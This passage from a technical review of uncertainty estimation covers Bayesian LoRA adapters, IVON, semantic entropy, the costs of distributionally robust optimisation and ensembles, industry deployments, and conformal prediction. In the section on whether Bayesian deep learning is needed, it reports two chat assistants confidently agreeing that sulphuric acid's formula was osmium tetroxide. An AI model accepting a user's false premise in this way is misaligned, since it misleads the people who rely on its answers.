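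The χ² version matched or beat the baseline on every programming test with Qwen3-8B. But on the hardest test, LiveCodeBench, simple training on example answers scored 40.5%, as high as the KL version and slightly higher than the χ² version, so the training method mattered at least as much as robustness there.

### Posteriors over adapters

A posterior over all the weights of a large language model is expensive to store and to sample. Most Bayesian work therefore treats only an adapter as uncertain. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

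W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, B and A together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in W₀.

Adam Yang and colleagues applied the Laplace approximation to such adapters in 2023. Even an adapter can be too large for a full covariance matrix. One with two adapted matrices in each of 32 layers has 4.2 million weights, and its covariance matrix would take about 70 terabytes. Yang's team instead kept a compressed version of the correlations within each layer. The method improved LLaMA2-7B's calibration on multiple-choice common-sense questions. It starts after ordinary training, so developers can apply it to existing adapters.

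Variational methods learn the distribution during fine-tuning. In 2024, Yibin Wang and colleagues proposed one that learns a mean and a variance for each entry of A and a single value for each entry of B. The additional storage is very small compared with the frozen model. Prediction takes more compute, because averaging over ten draws of the adapter requires ten passes through the whole model.

Samplawski and colleagues found that a variational adapter can improve calibration under shift far more than an ensemble of adapters does, but in their tests it had no clear advantage over temperature scaling, which fits only one number.

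An adapter posterior also represents only part of the uncertainty. If the frozen weights contain a wrong date for a battle, every model sampled from the posterior has the same wrong date unless fine-tuning corrected it. Toure and Stephens raise a related objection, that methods built on a pretrained network give up learning the uncertainty from the start.

Toure and Stephens acknowledge that Bayesian networks have largely remained confined to small problems. Their low-rank posterior covers every weight matrix in a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Sampling the table of token vectors, which has one row per token in the vocabulary, would normally take a lot of computation. But a training batch uses only some of the rows, so the method samples only the numbers needed for those. With 50,000 tokens, vectors of length 512, rank 16 and 2,000 different tokens in a batch,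 it draws about 40,000 numbers instead of 25.6 million.

### Variational training of a whole network

IVON (improved variational online Newton) is an optimiser that trains all the weights of a large network variationally. Yuesong Shen and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It gives every weight its own normal distribution with mean m and variance s², and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a value w for each weight from its distribution.
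2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the drawn weights.
3. Estimate the curvature of the loss as g(w − m)/s², and add this to a running average h.
4. Move m against the gradient, with smaller steps where h is large, and set s² = 1/(λ(h + δ)).

λ is usually the number of training examples, and δ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. The estimate in step 3 works because, if the loss has curvature c, its gradient at w contains the term c(w − m). Multiplying by (w − m)/s² and averaging over draws gives c.

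With a million examples and δ = 0.0001, a weight with curvature 0.01 gets a standard deviation of about 0.01, while a weight with no effect on the loss gets 0.1. IVON needs about as much memory as Adam, the usual optimiser, because Adam also stores one running average per weight to set its step sizes.

Shen and colleagues trained versions of the 2019 language model GPT-2 and several image networks from scratch. IVON matched or beat Adam at almost the same training cost, and averaging over sampled weights gave better-calibrated predictions. This counters the old objection that variational inference fails on large networks. However, IVON treats the weights as independent, so it can misjudge the uncertainty of predictions that depend on combinations of weights. If the data do not constrain a weight, δ and λ alone determine its spread.

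### Reading uncertainty in generated text

Studies of Bayesian language models often use multiple-choice questions because the possible answers are fixed. In free text, many sentences can have the same meaning, so the outputs of sampled networks may differ only in wording.

Suppose two networks are asked for the capital of Australia. One gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "It is Canberra" 10%, while the other gives them 10% and 90%. If each sentence is treated as a class, the entropy split gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.37 nats, more than half of the total, even though both networks put all their probability on the same fact. The problem grows with length, because small differences at each token multiply into large differences in the probability of a whole paragraph.

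A popular alternative samples several answers from one network and groups them by meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used a language model to judge whether two answers imply each other, then computed the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. They found that it predicted wrong answers better than the entropy over wordings did. Suppose six of ten answers say Canberra in four wordings (used three times, once, once and once), and four say Sydney in three wordings (used twice, once and once). The entropy over wordings is 1.83 nats, while the entropy over meanings is 0.67 nats.

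This method needs no posterior and works with any model from which the user can sample, but it cannot distinguish a model's lack of knowledge from a question with several right answers. Asked to name a European capital, an accurate model will give many different answers. The method also fails to detect errors that the model makes consistently, because the semantic entropy is zero if all ten answers are Sydney.

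A posterior over weights could help with both problems. The developer would draw several networks, sample several answers from each, group all the answers by meaning, and apply the entropy split to the groups. For the European capital, every network would give a similar spread of answers, so the epistemic part would be small. If some networks always generated Sydney and others always generated Canberra, the epistemic part would be large. With five networks and ten answers from each, the developer would have to generate 50 answers and compare their meanings. The result would also depend on the posterior. If only the adapter varies and the frozen weights lead every network to generate Sydney, the epistemic part is still zero.

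## What the methods cost and what production systems use

Every method so far needs more resources than ordinary training at some stage. Generating 50 answers to estimate how uncertain a language model is about one question is an extreme example. DRO needs most of its extra resources before deployment, for labels, tuning and sometimes computation, and the finished network runs as fast as any other. Most Bayesian methods add computation to every prediction.

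### What each method adds

The table gives each method's rough resource use as a multiple of one ordinary network's. M is the number of ensemble members, S the number of samples per prediction, s the number of samples per training step, and k the number of gradient steps in the search for a harmful input.

| Method | Training compute | Stored weights | Passes per prediction | Extra data or labels | Main settings |
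|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 | Held-out examples | None |
| CVaR or KL DRO | About 1 | 1 | 1 | Shifted validation data | α or radius |
| Group DRO | About 1 | 1 | 1 | Group of every training example | Groups, step size, regularisation |
| Wasserstein DRO with gradient search | 1 + k | 1 | 1 | Shifted validation data | Distance, radius or penalty, k |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | M | None | M |
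| Monte Carlo dropout | About 1 | 1 | S | None | Dropout rate, S |
| Mean-field variational inference | About s | 2 | S | None | Prior, s, S |
| SWAG | Slightly over 1 | Several | S | None | Learning rate, S |
| Last-layer Laplace | Slightly over 1 | 1, plus a covariance matrix | 1 | None | Prior variance |

The Wasserstein search can take more computation than any other part of training. With 100 gradient steps per update, as in the census experiment by Konti and colleagues, training takes about 100 times the usual computation. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (Özdemir, Streit and colleagues, 2026) explains that variational inference needs a separate forward and backward pass for each sampled set of weights, and that holding s sets at once takes about s times the memory. The Laplace approximation needs much less computation. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues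 (2024), in *Position*, a paper in favour of Bayesian deep learning, estimate that it adds a few passes through the training data.

A method's number of settings matters as well as its cost. An ensemble has one, the number of members, which is easy to choose. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) cites the original experiments, in which using more than ten members added little. Dropout has two, the number of passes and the dropout rate. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested many combinations of them because it was unclear which would best predict a driving system's failures. The rate is harder to set. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) attributes most of dropout's poor calibration relative to ensembles to its dependence on the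 rate.

### Five members or thirty samples before a deadline

Suppose a service has to answer each request within 50 milliseconds and spends 10 of them receiving the request and preparing the input. One pass through the network takes 8 milliseconds on a GPU. The network has 100 million weights of four bytes each, and the service receives 1,000 requests per second.

| | One network | Five ensemble members | 30 dropout samples |
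|---|---|---|---|
| Time if passes run one after another | 8 ms | 40 ms | 240 ms |
| Time if each pass has its own GPU | 8 ms | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| GPUs needed for all requests | 8 | 40 | 240 |
| Memory for one copy of the model | 0.4 GB | 2 GB | 0.4 GB |

The ensemble just meets the deadline when its members run one after another, while 30 dropout samples take six times the allowed time. Running the passes in parallel makes both fast enough, but it does not reduce the number of GPUs needed, because the total work is the same.

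On a lightly used GPU, 30 dropout passes may take less time than the table shows. The system can copy the input 30 times and process the copies as one batch, with a different set of units switched off in each. If a single input leaves most of the GPU idle, the batch takes only slightly longer than one pass. If other users' requests already fill the GPU, there is no idle capacity for the extra copies.

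Memory limits ensembles more than it limits dropout. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes two options, which are to keep all members in one GPU's memory or to spread them over several GPUs for speed. An ensemble that needs two gigabytes fits easily on one GPU, but five copies of a language model with 7 billion weights take 70 gigabytes even at two bytes per weight.

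Spreading the passes across GPUs also makes late answers more likely, because the average can't be computed until the slowest GPU finishes. If each pass independently has a 1% chance of missing the deadline, at least one pass is late for 4.9% of requests with five passes and 26% with 30. The service can instead average the passes that finish by the deadline, which makes the estimate slightly noisier.

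The developer could run five dropout samples within 40 milliseconds, but their average would be noisier than an average of 30. If the probability of the top answer varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.09 with five samples and 0.04 with 30. Adding samples reduces this noise but doesn't provide the variety of five independently trained networks, because all the dropout samples come from the neighbourhood of one solution.

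### What better engineering can cut

Özdemir and colleagues reduce the time and memory of Bayesian training by dividing the samples among GPUs. With s samples and p GPUs, each GPU draws s/p samples, and the GPUs average their gradients. Training time stayed almost constant when the number of samples grew with the number of GPUs. For a fixed amount of work, dividing the data, which is the usual approach, gave larger speed-ups. However, dividing the samples reduced the number of passes through the data that training needed, because each GPU altered the same images differently and this added variety.

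Other methods reduce the computation itself, for example by replacing sampling with a formula. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, treats the weights and the signals between layers as normally distributed, and computes the mean and variance of each layer's output from those of the layer before. A prediction then takes a single, more complicated pass. On small embedded processors, this was several orders of magnitude faster than straightforward sampling. It adds a further approximation, because a signal that has gone through a ReLU unit is no longer normally distributed.

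Another method, called distillation, trains a single student network to reproduce the averaged predictions of many networks. In *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) use such a student in applications that need real-time decisions. Distillation moves the computation needed for sampling from prediction to training. But the student learns to match the average only on the inputs the developer has, so it is not guaranteed to be as uncertain as the original networks on new kinds of input.

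A cascade runs the second ensemble member only if the first member's prediction is too uncertain. If 70% of requests stop after one member and the rest use all five, the average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 passes, and the service above needs 18 GPUs instead of 40. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) refines this rule for systems that accept or reject predictions. Its cascade runs further members only for inputs whose uncertainty is close to the threshold, since more computation is unlikely to change the decision for the others.

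Cascades have two weaknesses under distribution shift. An input that the first member gets wrong with high confidence leaves the cascade early, so the other members never process it. And if a shift makes 80% of requests uncertain, the average rises to 4.2 passes per request and the service needs 34 GPUs, just when its predictions are least reliable. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) partly addresses both. Its method computes an uncertainty u between 0 and 1 from the model's confidence and the rarity of the input's features, then gives the input at most K_max × u extra passes, rounded down. K_max sets the maximum load in advance.

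### The costs of training for a worst case

Faster hardware doesn't reduce most of the burden of using DRO. Group DRO, for example, needs group labels, and a person spending ten seconds on each image would take 278 hours to label 100,000 images with one attribute.

Methods without groups avoid this expense but have trouble with small batches. Suppose 1% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, and the developer trains for CVaR with α = 0.01. The CVaR over the full data is 1. In a random batch of 100, the worst 1% is a single example, and 37% of batches contain none of the high-loss examples. The average CVaR over batches is therefore 0.63, and with batches of ten it falls to 0.10.

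In the dual formula for CVaR, the quantity η + E[max(ℓ − η, 0)]/α is an ordinary average over examples when the cut-off η is fixed, so a batch estimates it without bias. The developer can adjust η slowly during training. The estimate is still very noisy, because at α = 0.01 only about one example in each batch of 100 contributes to the gradient, with 100 times its usual weight.

Wrong labels make this worse. If 5% of the labels are wrong and the mislabelled examples have the highest losses, CVaR with α = 0.1 gives them half of all the weight. A developer may have to clean the data before using DRO.

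Group DRO also lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues. In a product that makes ten million predictions a day, a two-point drop means 200,000 more errors a day, in exchange for protection against a shift that may not happen.

The lack of shifted validation data for choosing the radius is harder to overcome than any of these problems. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025) gives an example from online advertising, where a firm's click records come from adverts selected by its current model. In the experiment, the loss on held-out records did not reflect how candidate models would perform in production, which a firm can learn only by deploying them.

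A practitioner with data from several hospitals can simulate a shift by holding out one hospital at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one held out. Comparing ten candidate radii across five hospitals this way takes 50 training runs, ten times as many as a five-member ensemble, and measures only the differences among those five hospitals.

Software has become less of an obstacle. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source Python library of 79 methods, which covers 14 versions of DRO and nine types of model and works with the usual machine-learning tools. Developers who use it don't have to derive duals themselves, but they still have to decide which of the 14 versions matches the shift they expect.

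### The costs of acting on uncertainty

Bayesian methods are also harder to set up than ordinary training. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2025), a commentary by a co-author of the Papamarkou et al. paper, the developer has to specify a prior, choose an approximation that suits her budget, and find an implementation that works with her network. Some implementations do not support certain normalisation layers, and others fail with low-precision weights, which developers of large models commonly use to save memory.

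A finished uncertainty estimate has no value until someone decides what the system should do with it. Bayesian decision theory supplies a rule. The developer assigns a cost ℓ(h, y) to each action h when the true label is y, and the system takes the action with the lowest expected cost:

h* = argmin_h Σ_y ℓ(h, y) p(y|x, D)

Suppose that the loss is 100 for sending a patient with a tumour home, 10 for an unnecessary biopsy and 2 for a second opinion, which is always right about whether to do a biopsy. If the model gives a tumour probability p, the expected loss is 100p for sending the patient home, 10(1 − p) for a biopsy and 2 for the second opinion. The system should therefore ask for a second opinion when p is between 2% and 80%. If the loss for a second opinion is 5, the range shrinks to between 5% and 50%.

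Vadera and colleagues point out that these decisions are optimal only under the exact posterior, which large BNNs can only approximate. They train another network to adjust the approximate predictions so that the resulting decisions have lower loss. When the loss function changes, the developer retrains this small network and leaves the posterior unchanged.

The rule also has to fit the staff available. Suppose pathologists can review 20 slides a day and the model normally refers 20 of 200. If a new scanner raises the model's uncertainty so that it refers 80, 60 slides will have no reviewer that day. The hospital needs to decide in advance whether those slides wait, go to another hospital or are reported with the model's answer and a warning.

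### What organisations have put into use

Most published accounts of DRO in energy, logistics and finance describe tests on historical data. Firms have little reason to publish how they set their safety margins, so the literature may well understate how much they use DRO.

*Contributions to the Trustworthy Machine Learning Pipeline* (Pallage, 2025) uses Wasserstein DRO to predict the hourly consumption of non-residential buildings for Québec's virtual power plant, a system that coordinates many customers' electricity use as if they were one power station. It trains networks with one hidden layer by solving a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the best solution and the worst-case loss is exact. This avoids the incomplete search that undermines certificates for larger networks. Hilo, a company that works with the plant, paid for part of the research, which is a study on real data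 rather than a system in operation.

Logistics researchers have also used DRO in models and case studies, to plan stocks of several products on a limited budget and to design disaster relief networks. *Distributionally Robust Dynamic Inventory Control* (2026), which reviews this work, notes that the guarantees depend on the information used to build the ambiguity set.

Finance comes closest to routine use, but only to measure risk, not to train models. International banking rules base the capital that banks hold against market losses on expected shortfall at the 97.5% level. This is CVaR with α = 0.025, and so a worst-case expected loss over a set of reweighted distributions. Jose Blanchet, Lin Chen and Xun Yu Zhou used Wasserstein DRO to choose portfolios and tested them on past returns of S&P 500 shares. Such a test cannot show how the portfolios would perform in a market unlike those in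 the record.

Bayesian methods and ensembles have clearer deployments, particularly in advertising. JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, uses a model to decide which advertising traffic to block. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (2025) describes how its engineers limited the computation required. During training, a network with a SWAG posterior makes many passes, and a distilled student network learns to give the probabilities and their uncertainty in a single pass. The student scores traffic in batches, and the system puts the lowest-scoring traffic on a blacklist that it updates hourly. When a request arrives, the system only has to check it against the blacklist. The engineers piloted the model on 5% of live traffic, then extended it to all of it.

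Tencent uses a Gaussian process to predict clicks on adverts in Moments, the social feed of its WeChat app. The system ranks adverts by scores drawn at random from each advert's posterior, rather than by expected click rate, a method called Thompson sampling. If a familiar advert has a mean score of −3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new one has a mean of −3.2 with a standard deviation of 1, the new advert ranks higher in about 42% of draws. This gives the system a chance to learn whether people click on it. *Ads Recommendation in a Collapsed and Entangled World* (2024) reports that the value of sales rose by 1.92%.

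Airbnb's engineers needed uncertainty estimates for a model that chooses which area to search for homes when a guest enters a destination. According to *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024), they chose Monte Carlo dropout over ensembles, BNNs and several other methods because it required little change to the existing network and its repeated forward passes could run in parallel. They retrain the model every day on new bookings.

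JD.com exempts the most uncertain traffic from blocking, and Tencent shows uncertain adverts more often than their expected click rates justify. None of the companies discussed here uses uncertainty mainly as a warning. In advertising, mistakes do little harm, and user behaviour soon shows which predictions were wrong. A hospital can't experiment on its uncertain cases in this way, so success in advertising is weak evidence that these methods would work in medicine.

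The best-known work in medical imaging is retrospective. In 2017, Christian Leibig and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to existing photographs of the retina and found that setting aside the most uncertain images for a doctor improved diagnosis on the rest. No patient's treatment depended on the result.

Weather services have relied on ensembles for much longer, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began regular ensemble forecasts in 1992. The forecasts in its ensemble differ mainly in their estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, so they do not represent uncertainty about a network's weights. Google DeepMind's FGN (2025) is closer to a BNN because it combines separately trained networks with random changes inside each one. Google uses a version called WeatherNext 2 in its weather products. Forecasters can compare every prediction with the actual weather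 within days, which makes poor calibration much easier to notice and correct than in most other applications.

### The usual substitutes

Conformal prediction turns any model's scores into sets of labels that contain the right one at a stated rate. With n held-out examples and a permitted error rate α, the simplest version works as follows:

1. For each held-out example, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label.
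2. Sort these numbers and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest number. If q = 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A slide with probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5% therefore gets a set of two labels. A system could send every slide with more than one label to a pathologist.

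The guarantee holds if the new example is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The new example's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the first 90 with a probability of at least 90%. If the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, the sets become larger, but the coverage rate still holds.

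Gillis and Trappenberg stress two limits. The first is that distribution shift breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee no longer holds just when the developer needs it. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to restore it under covariate shift by reweighting the held-out examples, but the developer has to know how much more common each input has become, and reweighting can't represent inputs that are missing from those examples. The second limit is that the coverage rate is an average. If group A makes up 90% of users, prediction sets that cover 95% of group A and 45% of group B have 90% coverage overall. Calibrating each group separately fixes this, but again requires group labels.

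Monitoring with retraining does not prevent failures, but it limits how long they last if the developer notices them. The developer can see changes in the inputs immediately, but needs correct labels to detect a change in the label rule, and these may arrive late. A hospital that predicts readmission within 30 days has to wait a month for them. The hospital also needs enough labels to detect a fall in accuracy. A fall from 90% to 85% equals two standard errors with 144 labelled cases. If the fall affects only a group that makes up 10% of cases, the hospital needs about 1,440 labelled cases in total to detect it.

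Broader pretraining comes with no guarantee, but it often helps more than changing the training objective, as it did in Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds. It is also convenient because another organisation has usually paid for it. Developers rarely know exactly what the pretraining data contained, so they can't say which shifts the data covers.

When a model abstains on some cases and leaves them for human review, the developer can bound its error rate on the cases it keeps. The developer sets a confidence threshold on held-out data and computes the bound from the model's errors on the held-out cases above that threshold. Like conformal coverage, the bound relies on new cases resembling the held-out ones. After a shift, the model may keep many cases it confidently gets wrong, as Lehmann and colleagues' satellite classifiers did under cloud.

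### Is Bayesian deep learning needed?

Papamarkou and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on accuracy and neglected other things they need from a model. They illustrate this with a question about the chemical formula OS(=O)(=O)O, which is sulphuric acid. Two chat assistants accepted that it was osmium tetroxide, one with 100% confidence and the other with 90%.

They give reasons other than calibration for using Bayesian methods. A prior lets the developer include existing knowledge, which helps most when data are scarce, as in fine-tuning. A posterior can become the prior for the next batch of data, so the model can keep learning as conditions change. Epistemic uncertainty shows which new examples would be worth labelling. They also prefer Bayesian methods to conformal prediction because Bayesian methods do not assume exchangeability and can model data that are dependent across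 space or time.

The 2025 commentary also argues that the best decision can depend on how uncertain a prediction is. Suppose you have to be at work in 30 minutes. A route that takes 27 minutes, give or take 2, is better than one that takes 25, give or take 8, although the second is faster on average. A model that gives only the averages would lead you to choose the wrong route.

These are good reasons to want uncertainty estimates, but most of them do not require a posterior over weights. Conformal prediction can produce an interval for each route, and the rule for second opinions uses only the averaged probability p, which an ordinary calibrated network also supplies. A BNN does not need the exchangeability that conformal prediction assumes, but it does assume that its prior and model are right, and its intervals have no guaranteed coverage if either is wrong. The developer can use both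 methods by applying conformal prediction to the BNN's predictions.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that one larger network can provide the same benefits as a deep ensemble. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction by U = 1 − Σ p(y)², and split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average U of its members and the variance between the members' predictions. For example, if two members predict 90/10 and 50/50, their average U is 0.34 and the variance is 0.08. These add up to 0.42, the U of their averaged prediction of 70/30.

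Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images, but only as much as their individual uncertainty already implied. Among images with the same average U, the variance was almost the same for shifted and ordinary images, so disagreement gave little separate warning of unfamiliar data. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four small networks had nearly the same Brier score as one much wider network, and both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Across many architectures, ensembles and single networks showed the same relationship between performance on ordinary data and performance under shift.

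This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters in single networks and saw no improvement under medium and high shift. But Abe and colleagues compare an ensemble with a single network that is equally accurate on ordinary data, and doubling the filters may not have made the single networks that accurate. The results in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* also partly conflict with those of Abe and colleagues. In these experiments, ensembles used computation more efficiently than larger single networks at high computation budgets, and improved more reliably on out-of-distribution data. A larger network also needs more computation per prediction, so replacing an ensemble with one does not remove all the extra computation.

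Researchers also disagree about whether Bayesian methods now need little enough computation to be practical. The commentary by Papamarkou and colleagues describes recent methods as needing only marginally more computation than ordinary training, and IVON and the Laplace approximation support this. But the methods that need the least computation describe the posterior around a single solution, and the commentary says it is still an open question whether any scalable method can outperform deep ensembles. It also concedes that if uncertainty estimates take too much computation, a developer may do better to use that computation for a more accurate model, and that the field needs more applications that go beyond a proof of concept.

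Methods that need less computation are least adequate when a system has to choose which data to collect next. Two adverts may both have a predicted click rate of 5%, one after a million views and the other after ten. Temperature scaling treats them identically, as does any method that returns a single probability. Tencent's system keeps a distribution over the click rate, which captures how uncertain each estimate is. The system needs this information because showing the second advert would reveal far more about its click rate than another view of the first would about its own.
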